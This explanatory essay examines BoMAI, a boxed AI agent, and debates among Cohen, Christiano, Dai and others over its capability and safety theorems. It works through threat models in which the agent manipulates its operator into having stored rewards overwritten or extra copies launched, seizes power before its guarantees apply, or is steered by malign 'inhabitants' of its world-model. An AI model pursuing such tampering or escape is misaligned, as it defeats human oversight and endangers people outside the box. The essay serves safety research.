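Cohen and colleagues say that BoMAI learns to do its tasks as well as a person, since their result holds for any tasks the operator chooses to reward. They are right that the result is this general, as the same algorithm would catch up with a mentor who writes proofs or one who plans experiments, without anyone adapting it to either.

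Theorem 4 would mean little by itself, though, because a machine that handed every episode to the mentor would satisfy it perfectly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a person is part of BoMAI, and that readers might object to needing a general intelligence to make one. They respond with Theorem 1, which shows that BoMAI relies on that person less and less. Together, the two theorems show that the machine itself learns to do the tasks.

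Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI will eventually earn at least as much reward as its mentor. That is a more exact description of their result than "human-level intelligence", because how capable BoMAI must become depends on the mentor. If the mentor knows no chemistry, the theorem guarantees only that BoMAI will earn at least as much reward for its chemistry as someone who knows none. The guarantee is also about reward, which the operator gives for answers that seem good. The theorem sets no time limit, so BoMAI could perform very badly for longer than anyone would be willing to wait.

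Cohen and his coauthors expect BoMAI to perform far better than they have proved. In both papers they speculate that it would be "vastly superhuman", because it draws the best possible inferences from what it observes. They suspect that no person comes close to learning everything their own observations could teach them. They argue that if an operator supplied enough data about cancer, BoMAI would learn to predict the effects of treatments and could propose groundbreaking research, even if its mentor was not especially good at studying cancer. When Christiano asked on the forum why not just use such a good world-model to simulate a person and give them a long time to think, Cohen replied that BoMAI would be vastly superhuman, and added, "I know I don't prove it".

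There is some evidence that an agent can learn to outperform its mentor. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested an agent called Mentee, a relative of BoMAI that plans further ahead, in a simple simulated environment where some mistakes were permanent. It did better than both its weak mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues also point to the first expert-level programs for Go and StarCraft, whose training included exploration guided by people. But unlike BoMAI, programs like these can also experiment freely by themselves, because losing a game harms nobody.

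The conjecture is plausible, but it depends on BoMAI's model being right about actions that neither BoMAI nor the mentor has taken, which the theorems don't guarantee. A plan far better than anything the mentor would try is likely to involve such actions. If the model's prediction for the plan is too high, BoMAI tries it, gets less reward than predicted and learns from the result. If the prediction is too low, BoMAI doesn't try the plan, and the mistake may never be discovered unless the mentor happens to try it. Cohen and colleagues are in effect assuming that a model that explains everything BoMAI has seen will also be right about much that it hasn't seen.

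## Why could an agent in a sealed room still want to change the outside world?

BoMAI acts on its beliefs about the room, and it could hold a false belief that its experience would never correct. Sealing the room is not enough, because BoMAI also has to learn that nothing it causes outside can affect the current episode's rewards.

BoMAI's predictions eventually become accurate, but only about actions that it or its mentor takes. Cohen and colleagues found a world-model that could predict every reward correctly as long as BoMAI behaved well, but would still give it a reason to interfere with the outside world.

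### Given reward and stored reward

The argument for BoMAI's indifference says that the operator has already given all the rewards by the time the door opens. The computer keeps those rewards in its memory, however, and Cohen and colleagues call silicon "a famously mutable substrate". BoMAI might therefore form either of two hypotheses about what its reward is:

- **The given-reward model:** the reward for a timestep is the number the operator enters.
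- **The stored-reward model:** the reward for a timestep is the number that the computer's memory finally holds for it.

Under the second hypothesis, an episode's rewards can still change after the door opens. BoMAI could persuade the operator to start a process outside that ends with a person or a machine overwriting the memory. BoMAI maximises whatever rewards its most probable world-model produces, with no built-in preference for one kind of reward over the other. If those rewards match what the memory will finally hold, BoMAI is in effect trying to control the memory.

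Suppose an episode has ten timesteps and good work earns 0.8 per step. BoMAI is sure that an operator it persuaded would change all ten stored rewards to 1. The two models then value its plans as follows.

| Plan | Given-reward model | Stored-reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Work for ten steps, no tampering | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Work for ten steps, then the operator leaves and has the memory changed | 8.0 | 10.0 |
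| The same, but one step goes on persuasion and earns only 0.3 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| Work for six steps, then the operator leaves and has the memory changed | 4.8 | 10.0 |

The third plan is worth 10.0 if the tampering works and 7.5 if it fails, so under the stored-reward model it beats honest work whenever the chance of success is above 20 per cent. BoMAI is still myopic, because it considers only the ten rewards of this episode, but myopia doesn't remove the incentive to tamper if BoMAI believes that those rewards can change later.

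### Why evidence cannot settle it

As long as nobody has altered the memory, the number the operator entered and the number the computer holds are the same. Both models then give the same probability to everything BoMAI has seen. If G is the given-reward model, S the stored-reward model and h the history, Bayes' rule gives

w(S | h) ÷ w(G | h) = [w(S) ÷ w(G)] × [P<sub>S</sub>(h) ÷ P<sub>G</sub>(h)] = w(S) ÷ w(G)

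The second ratio is always 1, so whichever model starts ahead stays ahead by the same factor. A slightly wrong model that gives each observation only 99 per cent of the probability that the true model gives it would fall behind after about 690 timesteps, even if it started with a lead of 1,000 to 1, whereas the stored-reward model could keep that lead for a billion episodes.

The two models disagree only about actions that BoMAI hasn't taken, namely those that lead to tampering. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen explained that such off-policy predictions never get tested. As long as BoMAI behaves as its designers hope, it can't find out which model is right.

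Christiano doubted that this called for a special remedy. He said that whenever BoMAI acted on a plan to corrupt its memory, the two models would disagree about what it was doing. He assumed, as the theorem does, that nobody really corrupts the memory. The stored-reward model would then lose some probability after each attempt, so there could be only finitely many attempts. Cohen replied that this amounts to trial and error with unsafe policies. He wanted BoMAI to become safe without having to do anything dangerous first. If Christiano's assumption is false, a successful attempt would also change the record BoMAI learns from, and the altered record would count as evidence for the stored-reward model.

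The designers also cannot simply exclude the stored-reward model, because nothing in a world-model need be labelled "memory" or "operator". Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that a causal diagram with good properties doesn't guarantee that an agent in the situation it describes will behave well.

### Running the same episode again

A commenter on the first draft asked whether BoMAI, if episode 117 started badly, might arrange for that episode to happen many more times, mostly with higher rewards. Cohen first answered that this could not happen in any of BoMAI's world-models, because each one represents episode 117 as just one stretch of actions on an input tape and one stretch of replies and rewards on an output tape.

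A later, sharper version of the objection was that BoMAI might care only about its current run but be unsure which run that is. It could then write a message that led people to start more copies of it in which episode 117 went well, to make it more likely that it is in one of those runs.

Suppose BoMAI has earned nothing in the first five steps and expects 0.8 for each of the other five, for a total of 4.0. If its message leads someone to start 99 more runs that each earn 10.0, the average over all 100 runs is 9.94. Under a world-model in which BoMAI receives the reward of a randomly chosen run, sending the message would therefore raise its expected reward from 4.0 to 9.94.

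Cohen agreed that one could construct such a world-model. But he said that this model "has the same form" as the stored-reward model, because nobody could start the extra runs until the operator had left the room. In both, the reward depends on something that BoMAI's actions during the episode cause to happen outside the room after the episode. He added that BoMAI would reject the model if two runs ever received different replies or rewards.

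The exchange shows that the stored-reward model is one of many world-models of this form. A rule about memory cells alone would not be enough, because any remedy has to work against every such model, including ones nobody has thought of.

### A machine with two kinds of memory

Evidence can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, so the prior has to. Cohen and colleagues chose to distinguish them by memory, because a dangerous model needs memory that a harmless one doesn't to keep track of the outside world while the door is shut.

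In their design, every world-model is a Turing machine. This is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes divided into cells. What it does next depends on the symbols it is reading and on which of a finite number of internal states it is in. Each of BoMAI's machines has five tapes:

- The action tape lists BoMAI's messages, which the machine can read but not change.
- The noise tape supplies random bits, so that the machine can produce different results on different runs. How often a result comes up is the probability that the world-model gives it.
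- The output tape receives the operator's replies and the rewards.
- A short work tape has a fixed number of cells, ℓ.
- A long work tape has no limit.

During an episode, the machine reads actions and writes replies and rewards, but it cannot move along the long tape, so its working memory is in effect the ℓ cells of the short tape. Between episodes, it can use the long tape freely but cannot write any output. A new episode starts when it reads the next action.

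A machine that predicts accurately and uses little short-tape memory could work like this:

1. Between episodes, it simulates the outside world on the long tape up to the moment when the operator shuts the door. This covers anything that might affect the coming episode, such as how well the operator slept.
2. It copies a description of the room, including the operator, onto the short tape.
3. During the episode, it updates only the room. For each of BoMAI's messages, it works out what the operator will type and what reward the operator will give.
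4. After the episode, it returns to the long tape and lets the outside world catch up with the time that has passed, including whatever the operator does on leaving.

This machine models the outside world as frozen while the door is shut. Its predictions are still correct, because nothing that happens outside during the episode can affect the room. An agent that plans with this machine sees no benefit in changing the outside world, because in the model nothing outside changes until all the rewards are on the output tape.

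The stored-reward model can't defer its computation in this way. It has to output each reward during the episode, but that reward depends on what happens after the door opens. So it must predict whether the operator will try to have the memory changed and whether the attempt will succeed. It has to do this on the short tape, in addition to simulating the room.

Locking the long tape also prevents a shortcut. If the tape were unlocked, a machine could calculate between episodes what every possible conversation would lead to outside, then look up the answers during the episode. With the tape locked, the machine would have to fit that enormous table, or a compressed version of it, onto the short tape.

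The method depends on walls that block influences in both directions. If noise from the street could affect the operator's replies, an accurate model would have to simulate the street during the episode. The true model would then also need memory for the outside world, so its memory needs would be closer to those of the stored-reward model.

### How large the penalty has to be

BoMAI's prior gives a world-model a weight proportional to β<sup>ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the number of cells on the short tape and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose. Each extra cell multiplies the weight by β, so a smaller β penalizes extra cells more heavily.

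The full version in the 2021 paper also counts internal states, because a machine can use them to store information. Doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. Cohen and colleagues therefore define a model's space as ℓ + log<sub>2</sub> S, where S is its number of states. A machine with 100 cells and 1,024 states has a space of 110. The prior is

w(ν) ∝ β<sup>ℓ + log<sub>2</sub> S</sup> ÷ (S² × N<sub>S</sub>)

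Here N<sub>S</sub> is the number of different machines with S states, which grows exponentially with S. Dividing by it spreads the weight evenly over all machines of that size. Dividing by S² gives larger machines less weight as a group, so BoMAI favours simple algorithms as well as ones that use little memory.

Those two preferences may conflict. In the 2019 draft, Cohen and his coauthors said they had weak evidence that the harmless model was simpler, but they did not want to rely on it. Suppose instead that everything in the prior except the memory penalty favours the tampering model by 1,000 to 1, and that the tampering model needs 20 more cells than the harmless one.

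With β at 0.9, the penalty for 20 cells is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.12. The tampering model still leads by about 122 to 1, and no amount of ordinary experience will change that. With β at 0.5, the penalty is 0.5<sup>20</sup>, or about one in a million, and the tampering model trails by about 1,000 to 1. It loses its lead when β falls below about 0.71. If the tampering model needed only one extra cell, β would have to be below 0.001 for it to fall behind.

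BoMAI plans with only its most probable model, so it is enough for the harmless model to be ahead. That would not be enough for an agent that averaged over its models. In the second plan in the table, persuasion doesn't reduce the reward, so the given-reward model puts the plan level with honest work at 8.0. With 99.9 per cent of its belief on that model and 0.1 per cent on the stored-reward model, an averaging agent would value the plan at 0.999 × 8.0 + 0.001 × 10.0 = 8.002. Honest work would still be worth 8.0, so the agent would choose the tampering, and it would do so however small the stored-reward model's share became.

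A severe penalty could also make learning much slower, because it applies to the true model as well. If an accurate simulation of the room takes a million cells, β = 0.9 multiplies its weight by about 10<sup>−45,757</sup> and β = 0.5 by about 10<sup>−301,030</sup>. Nobody knows how many extra cells a tampering model would need, or how much the rest of the prior would favour it, so the designers cannot calculate the mildest safe β. The safety theorem guarantees only that the probability of success approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

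### The earlier remedy: amnesia and a time limit

The 2019 drafts penalised computing time instead of memory. Each world-model had a budget of computation steps per episode, and a larger budget meant a lower prior.

A time penalty alone would not have separated the two models, because both have to simulate the outside world at some point. The given-reward model has to do so because what happens between episodes affects the next one. The stored-reward model does so earlier, which need not take any longer. Cohen and his coauthors therefore added a step to make the early simulation useless. The operator would leave through an antechamber where, with a certain probability, a procedure would erase the operator's memory of the episode.

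If the operator forgot everything, the episode could not influence the outside world. The stored-reward model would have to predict during the episode whether the operator would forget, then simulate the future that followed. If the prediction was wrong, the model would have to go back and simulate the other future. With the chance of amnesia at one half, any prediction would be wrong half the time. The given-reward model could wait until the outcome was known, so it would never have to simulate a second future.

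The draft relied on the assumption that at least some of the work on the wrong future is wasted. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, won one of Cohen's prizes for questioning it. He argued that operators think about what will happen after they leave, so a model has to simulate those thoughts to predict their replies, and it might reuse that work when it simulates the actual future. Cohen conceded that some reuse was possible but thought it would never be complete, because no operator imagines everything outside the room that could affect later episodes.

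Christiano found a different problem in the first draft. The draft measured a machine's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that could print the machine's description, with no limit on how long that program could run. The program could therefore compute the predictions for the first N episodes in advance and print a machine that stored them in a table. That machine would be very fast, and the program would be only slightly longer.

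Christiano assumed that an honest simulation takes at least 10<sup>15</sup> steps and that β is below 0.999. The time penalty would then divide the simulation's weight by at least e<sup>10<sup>12</sup></sup>. By his estimate, the honest simulation could not overtake the tables until N was larger than any number a trillion-bit program could print. Cohen accepted the point and noted in an edit to *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that the May 2019 version counted the machine's internal states instead. A machine with a large built-in table needs many states, so it no longer gets a high prior.

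The May version also changed the agent's description from "benign" to "unambitious". Dai had objected to "benign" because such an agent would still hack its operator's mind for reward if it could. The published papers apply "benign" only to world-models.

The amnesia chamber was a serious drawback. It inconvenienced operators, and those who forgot the episode could not tell anyone what BoMAI had said. At the most effective setting, half of its answers would be lost. The memory penalty made the chamber unnecessary, because it lowers a model's weight for simulating the outside world at the wrong time, even if none of the work is wasted. When the AAAI version came out in February 2020, Cohen wrote that the new prior was "totally different, and much better". The safety argument no longer needed the assumption about wasted work. It relied instead on the Space Requirements Assumption, under which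 any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.

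## What does the safety theorem prove, and is its main assumption believable?

Cohen and colleagues prove that if the Space Requirements Assumption is true, a severe enough space penalty makes it very likely that BoMAI will eventually plan only with world-models that give it no reason to affect the outside world. They call this the Eventual Benignity Theorem. The proof is short, and the harder tasks are defining "benign" and deciding whether to believe the assumption.

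### When is a world-model benign?

A world-model is a program that outputs replies and rewards, and nobody can tell by looking inside it where its rewards "come from". Cohen and colleagues therefore compare its rewards with things that could be measured in the real world.

Formally, a real-world feature F is a partial function from the state of the world to the numbers between 0 and 1. Because F is partial, it need not have a value at every moment, but it must have one at least once between any two consecutive actions, whatever BoMAI does. F<sub>(i,j)</sub> is the first value that F takes after action j of episode i.

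A world-model models F if, for every sequence of actions, the rewards it outputs have the same probabilities as the values F would take in reality. An agent that maximises reward according to this model therefore maximises F in the real world.

The number the operator enters for a timestep is one feature, and the number the computer's memory holds for that timestep just before BoMAI's next action is another. The two always agree during an episode. But after the last timestep, BoMAI doesn't act again until the next episode, and by then the operator may have gone outside and come back. If somebody has changed the memory in the meantime, the two numbers differ. In an episode of ten steps at 0.8 each, changing the last stored reward to 1 would raise the total from 8.0 to 8.2.

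A world-model is benign if it models a feature F whose values in episode i do not depend on outside events affected by BoMAI's actions in that episode. A model of the entered number is benign, but a model of the stored number is not. BoMAI's actions in an episode cannot affect events from before it, so a benign model can take into account that the operator slept badly.

A world-model whose rewards match no real-world feature at all also counts as non-benign, which makes the assumption harder to satisfy.

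Cohen and colleagues do not specify what the state of the world consists of. They admit that making the definitions mathematically precise would be an enormous project, but their argument requires only that somebody could do it in principle.

### What counts as accurate?

The assumption concerns only world-models that predict well. A model ν is ε-accurate on-policy after episode i if

d(P<sub>μ</sub>, P<sub>ν</sub>) ≤ ε

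where μ is the true environment, and both probabilities take the history so far and BoMAI's policy as given. The distance d, called total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that μ and ν give to any event in the whole of the future.

This standard is very strict. Suppose the operator gives full reward with probability 0.80 at each timestep, independently of the others, and a model assigns 0.81. The distance is only 0.01 over one timestep but about 0.99 over 40,000, because by then the average reward is almost certainly enough to tell which number is right. A model with any such constant error fails the test for every ε below 1. Cohen and colleagues chose a strict standard so that the assumption would have to cover fewer models.

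The standard is strict only about the actions BoMAI's policy takes, however. A model can pass with wildly wrong predictions about everything else.

### The assumption and the lemma

Formally, the Space Requirements Assumption is that, with probability 1, if ε is small enough, then for every i, every world-model that is non-benign and ε-accurate on-policy after episode i uses more space than μ.

The intuition is that the room has a limited number of possible configurations, so tracking it takes a limited amount of memory, and tracking the outside world as well takes more.

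The theorem also needs a lemma, which Cohen and colleagues prove without this assumption. It shows that a small β eventually excludes every model that uses more space than the true one:

lim<sub>β→0</sub> P(from some episode on, the most probable model uses no more space than μ) = 1

The proof treats all the models that use more space than μ as a single bundle, whose prior is the sum of their priors. It then compares the probabilities that the bundle and the truth assign to the history. The ratio of the bundle's probability to the truth's behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays a game that is at best fair. The gambler's chance of ever reaching £1,000 is at most one in 1,000. Likewise, the bundle has at most a 1/c chance of repeatedly predicting the history c times as well as the truth.

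Therefore, if the truth's prior is more than c times the bundle's, the probability that the bundle keeps returning to the top is below 1/c. No single model in the bundle can outweigh the whole bundle, so the same bound applies to all of them. As β shrinks, the ratio of the truth's prior to the bundle's grows without limit, so the bound goes to zero.

### The proof in three premises

1. With probability 1, BoMAI's most probable world-model eventually becomes ε-accurate on-policy and remains so. This follows from Hutter's 2009 theorem on prediction with the most probable hypothesis.
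2. Any world-model that is this accurate and non-benign uses more space than the truth. This is the Space Requirements Assumption.
3. The most probable world-model eventually uses no more space than the truth. This is the lemma, and its probability approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

Suppose that the most probable model were non-benign in some episode after both of these dates. It would be accurate by the first premise, so by the second it would use more space than the truth, which contradicts the third. The model must therefore be benign:

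lim<sub>β→0</sub> P(from some episode on, the most probable model is benign) = 1

The argument is valid, and Hutter's theorem and the lemma both have proofs. Whether BoMAI really becomes unambitious depends on the second premise.

### No date and no recipe for β

The order of the two limits matters. The designers first fix β, and BoMAI then runs for an unlimited number of episodes. For any particular β, BoMAI may still have some chance of never settling on benign models. The theorem guarantees only that the designers can make this chance as small as they like by choosing a small enough β. It doesn't guarantee that BoMAI will settle by any particular time.

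In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Dai worried that the more world-models BoMAI went through, the more chances a bad one would have to be selected. Cohen told him to check the order of the quantifiers, since a single β works against all the models at once. The published proof gets the same result by grouping the models together.

If one instead fixed the episode and let β shrink, the most probable model would use almost no memory and predict almost nothing. Dai raised the corresponding case for the draft's time penalty, where the most probable model would copy out random bits. Cohen agreed and said that this would make BoMAI useless for a long time, but not dangerous.

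How small β has to be depends on the true environment, which nobody knows. Suppose that in the 2020 version the true environment has a prior weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup> before the memory penalty. β would have to be about 10<sup>−304</sup> for the lemma's proof to guarantee a 99.9 per cent chance of success. Each extra memory cell would then have to improve a model's predictions of the history by a factor of 10<sup>304</sup> to offset the penalty. A much larger β might be enough in practice, but the proof doesn't show whether it would be.

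Dai pointed out that designers could not find a good β by trial and error, because an error might be catastrophic. Cohen suggested starting with a β that was too small and raising it. Dai replied that designers would still need to know where the unsafe values began, or they could overshoot.

Cohen then proposed keeping β at a safe value and excluding world-models that did less than a minimum amount of computation. The minimum would rise each episode until BoMAI performed as well as a person. He added that he needed to think about it more carefully. The proposal was for the draft's time penalty, and it requires already knowing a safe β. The published papers require a "sufficiently extreme" penalty but don't specify its value.

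### Evidence from ten simulated tasks

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the September 2019 leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks for testing reinforcement learners. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest neural network among those that used one and scored above the median.

They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and an environment's size by its state dimension, which is how many numbers describe its state. They left out tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, because this measure of size breaks down there, and several others that had no suitable agent, which left ten tasks.

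| Task | State dimension | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Width tends to rise with dimension, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. But the two BipedalWalker tasks have the same dimension, and the network for the harder one is four times as wide, so something other than the size of the environment must account for that difference. The widths also come from whatever networks people happened to submit, and much narrower ones might have done just as well.

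A more basic problem is that most of these networks choose actions rather than predict what the environment will do next, so they provide little evidence about how much memory a world-model needs. They also had to perform well throughout their environment, whereas a non-benign world-model in BoMAI has to be right only about what happens under BoMAI's policy, and its predictions about tampering are never tested.

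Cohen and colleagues say they "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They present the data mainly to show that the assumption is testable. As a next step, they suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, but they had found no existing data for this comparison. They also suggest that the assumption might follow from other reasonable assumptions, but they do not derive it.

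### The outside world in the operator's head

Krueger objected to the 2019 draft that a model could reuse its simulation of the operator's thoughts about the outside world. The objection applies as naturally to memory as to computing time. An accurate model of the room already contains the operator's rough picture of the outside world, so it might need little extra memory to simulate outside events as well.

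Cohen replied that no operator imagines every outside event that matters for later episodes. That was a good answer for the draft, but in the published design a model can wait until the episode is over to simulate most of those events. During the episode, the stored-reward model has to simulate only the outside events that determine the final contents of the computer's memory.

Getting these exactly right for every possible conversation would still take far more than what is in an operator's head. The objection therefore shows that the extra memory may be smaller than it first seems, but not that it is zero. The theorem requires only some extra memory, but the designers would want a lot, because a smaller difference requires a smaller β. If everything else in the prior favoured the non-benign model by 1,000 to 1, a difference of a million cells would outweigh that even with β at 0.99999.

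A cruder model could avoid simulating the outside world. It could give full reward whenever the operator has firmly decided to have the memory changed, and otherwise give the number the operator enters. This model meets the definition of benign because the decision is a state of the operator's brain, which is inside the room. Yet an agent that planned with it would try to talk the operator into tampering.

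The lemma would still exclude this model for a small enough β, if recognising such a decision takes even slightly more space than the true model uses. But the example shows that "benign" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because a benign model can still reward an intention that would lead to effects in the outside world, as long as the reward doesn't depend on the effects themselves.

### Saving memory on conversations that never happen

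The assumption compares the true model, which must be accurate about every conversation BoMAI could have with the operator, with a non-benign model, which has to be accurate only on-policy. The non-benign model can therefore leave out any conversation that BoMAI's policy never leads to.

A commenter on the draft described a model that takes advantage of this. It correctly predicts the rewards for anything the mentor might do and for the one action it favours, and it predicts zero reward for everything else without simulating the result. The commenter mainly worried that such a model might be steering BoMAI towards the model's own goals, but also noted that it would save computation.

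Cohen answered that the model would be benign unless it chose the favoured action for its effects on the outside world, in which case the draft's assumption ruled it out. On the savings, he said only on-policy computation counted. That answer does not obviously apply to the published prior, which penalises the length of a tape fixed in advance. The true model's tape has to be long enough for the most demanding conversation possible, even if that conversation never takes place.

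Suppose the most demanding possible conversation takes 1.2 million cells to simulate, but the conversations BoMAI actually has take at most 1 million. A model that can simulate only the actual conversations has 200,000 cells left over. If its calculations about the outside world fit in those cells, the model is accurate, non-benign and no larger than the true model, so the assumption is false.

Nobody knows whether such a model exists. It would also need some way to recognise the conversations it should ignore. But the assumption rests on the intuition that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone. This is hard to dispute when both models describe the whole room, but much less certain when one can leave parts of it out. The intuition also gives no reason to think that models matching no real-world feature, which also count as non-benign, must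 be large.

### Does the theorem need the space penalty?

Christiano's objection to the draft was that the stored-reward model would lose probability each time BoMAI acted on it. This objection applies equally to the space penalty. If he is right, Cohen could have reached a similar result without treating memory specially.

Suppose the stored-reward model starts with a lead of 1,000 to 1 over the given-reward model and predicts a 90 per cent chance that a tampering plan will work. BoMAI tries the plan and nobody changes the memory. The stored-reward model gave this outcome only a 10 per cent chance, so its lead falls to 100 to 1. After three failures the two models are level, and after a fourth the given-reward model is ahead.

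Christiano argued that if the two models never disagree about anything BoMAI does, it does not matter which is more probable. He acknowledged one complication: a bad model might lead BoMAI to avoid a good action by predicting too little reward for it. But if the mentor tried that action, BoMAI would discover the mistake.

Christiano's argument shows that BoMAI eventually stops *acting* on an incentive to tamper, whereas Cohen's theorem concerns the model BoMAI plans with. A stored-reward model that expected every tampering attempt to fail could remain the top-ranked model forever without causing any trouble. Christiano's version does not need the Space Requirements Assumption, and it seems good enough for someone who cares only about what BoMAI does in the long run.

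Cohen did not want to rely on such trial and error. Christiano replied that this aim went beyond what the theorem proves, and he doubted that the special treatment of memory was enough to achieve it. He thought many things besides memory could cause similar trouble, and that the theorem covered them only because it allows any finite number of mistakes. Cohen disagreed, and described the real result as "off-policy predictions approaching their benign output without ever being tested".

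Both arguments also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues note that all results in computer science rely on this assumption. It is harmless for most programs, since a sorting program, for example, can't influence whether someone rewrites its memory. But BoMAI might be able to, and the space penalty is meant to prevent such tampering. If an early attempt at tampering succeeded, the history would no longer come from the process that the proof describes, and the theorem would not apply.

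The space penalty improves on Christiano's version in one respect. Without it, a stored-reward model that starts ahead loses its lead only if BoMAI tries to tamper and fails. With a small enough β, the given-reward model can be ahead from the start, so that BoMAI never tries. The theorem allows this but does not guarantee it.

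## Is the agent safe before the limit is reached?

Nobody has proved that BoMAI is safe before the limit is reached. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that he suspects BoMAI is unambitious for its entire lifetime, but he put "asymptotically" in the title because he had only proved that it eventually becomes unambitious.

### What "eventually" allows

The safety theorem covers BoMAI's behavior only from some episode onwards. An agent that tried to have its memory altered throughout its first million episodes, and never tried again, would still satisfy the theorem.

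Early mistakes are acceptable in many programs. A spam filter that makes 10,000 mistakes and then no more is still good, because people can delete the spam. But if a very capable agent took power from people even once, they might never get it back, and its good behaviour in later episodes would not help them. Christiano pointed out that arguments about the limit assume people can run enough episodes without anything bad happening first.

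Dai asked Cohen for a bound on how long BoMAI would take to become benign. Cohen had none, and said he had not yet thought the question through very carefully. Dai suggested that people need either a guarantee that every episode is benign or a limit on the total harm. The published papers offer only informal claims about the period before BoMAI is almost certainly unambitious.

### The lesson of the door

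In their main informal argument, Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to learn that it gets no more reward for an episode once the door opens early, long before it knows enough about the outside world to plan to take power. They write that the mentor's episodes could easily teach it this fact about reward. Learning about the outside world in detail is harder because BoMAI never observes it directly and has to work out what it is like from what operators type.

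The agent should learn the first lesson quickly. Suppose the operator leaves halfway through 20 of the early episodes. A world-model that each time assigned a 50% probability to some reward arriving afterwards would have its weight halved 20 times, to about a millionth of its original value.

But the same 20 episodes also fit the rule "no more reward, unless somebody later changes the numbers in memory". This is the stored-reward model again, and no number of early exits is evidence against it. The argument therefore gives a good reason to think that BoMAI would at first be too ignorant to be dangerous, but a weaker reason to think that it would have the right belief about its reward by the time it was no longer ignorant.

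### A long opening under the mentor

Cohen also suggested letting the human mentor choose every action for the first E episodes. The proof of the safety theorem relies on two points in time. After the first, the most probable world-model never uses more resources than the true one. After the second, it accurately predicts the results of BoMAI's own behaviour. If E is large enough, the first point passes while the mentor is still choosing every action.

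During the opening period, when the mentor acts, BoMAI learns the results of the mentor's actions. Once BoMAI takes over, it will take other actions, and its model may be wrong about their results. The second date therefore can't pass during the opening period, and making that period longer only delays it.

That leaves a period when BoMAI is in control but may have a wrong model of its own actions. Cohen compared this to a self-driving car, which is dangerous only if it is confused. He couldn't think of a dangerous model that would plausibly be the most probable one during that period. He added that this was weak evidence, since it had taken him months to notice the stored-reward model.

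Cohen was discussing the draft, but the published proof has the same two dates. The memory penalty makes the first date easier to deal with. The gambling bound behind the lemma covers every episode at once. If β is small enough for the proof to guarantee a 99.9 per cent chance of success, then with at least that probability no model larger than the true one ranks highest in any episode, including the first. The only danger would then be from models that are no larger than the true one but less accurate.

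### World-models with inhabitants

The most serious objection to BoMAI's early safety is about models of this kind. Christiano first made the argument in 2016 about the universal prior, the one that AIXI uses. Five years later he retold it as a story in the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. It goes roughly like this:

1. A very short program can describe a whole universe. Conway's Game of Life, for example, is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules, and people have built working computers inside it. In some such universe, intelligent life evolves.
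2. The inhabitants discover that their physics is a short program. They suspect that somebody elsewhere is using that program as a hypothesis, and they would like to influence that person's decisions.
3. To serve as a hypothesis, the program must also specify which part of its universe to read as output. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives the example of one cell sampled at a certain frequency. The inhabitants work out which parts are likely candidates, take control of them, and write there what the predictor elsewhere is about to observe.
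4. They go on predicting correctly until their program is the leading hypothesis. Then, at a moment that matters, they write something false.

The attempt need not use many of their resources. If only one such civilisation in a hundred tries, the hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of 100, or about 7 bits.

In BoMAI's case, the inhabitants would predict the operator's replies and rewards. At the chosen moment, they would predict full reward for one particular message and no reward for any other. BoMAI would send that message, which might be designed to make the operator do something disastrous after leaving the room, and the door rule would not prevent this. BoMAI would still be myopic and have no goals in the outside world, since the plan would belong to the inhabitants of its world-model.

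Such a hypothesis could beat the true one because its description might be shorter. The true hypothesis has to describe our physics and then pick out one room from everything in the universe. The rival's program can leave out part of that description, because its inhabitants would be looking for predictors whose decisions matter. Suppose the true hypothesis takes 400 bits for the physics and 600 for the room. The rival might take 300 bits for its simpler universe, 200 for where to read its output and 200 for the chance that its inhabitants choose to imitate this room. It would then start with 2<sup>300</sup> times as much weight as the true hypothesis, and it would keep that lead as long as it predicted equally well. Nobody knows the real numbers, and much of the debate is about whether they favour the rival at all.

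### Short to describe, slow to run

Dai raised this objection to BoMAI and won $120 for it, the largest of Cohen's prizes. He argued that the draft's time penalty gave the true model very low weight because quantum physics is so slow to simulate. The leading model might instead be an alien superintelligence that lived in a simpler world and had invented fast ways to predict the operator.

Cohen replied that such a model would be too slow. It would have to simulate the aliens, have them run their prediction method, and at some point have them betray BoMAI. A model that only ran the prediction method would do less work, so BoMAI should choose that one instead.

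Dai answered that B might still be shorter, because a fast method for predicting a person could take far more bits to write down than a being with a reason to invent one. He compared it to programming a robot stranded on a planet without technology so that it eventually reaches another star. The shortest program that works is probably a general intelligence with the goal of getting there. Christiano made the same point. Suppose our physics takes n bits to describe and a good fast approximation takes N, which is much larger. Describing a machine with the approximation built in then requires N bits, while describing the aliens requires only n because they can work out the approximation themselves.

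Cohen's best answer was that an honest machine could take the same shortcut. "Do science" should be shorter than "do science, then betray", so a machine that only searches for good approximations should beat one that contains schemers. Christiano asked for a concrete search method that was no slower or more complex than beings with goals. Cohen had no specific method in mind, but noted that many of the algorithms most useful to humanity have short descriptions.

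They also disagreed about how slow the aliens would be. Cohen was 75 per cent confident that running a universe with evolved life would be drastically slower than running the method directly, and 97 per cent confident that it would take at least twice as long. Dai suggested that a general intelligence could have the most heavily used part of the method built in. Cohen said this would lengthen its description. Christiano thought a speed penalty would reliably exclude such beings only if it was so strong that simplicity no longer counted.

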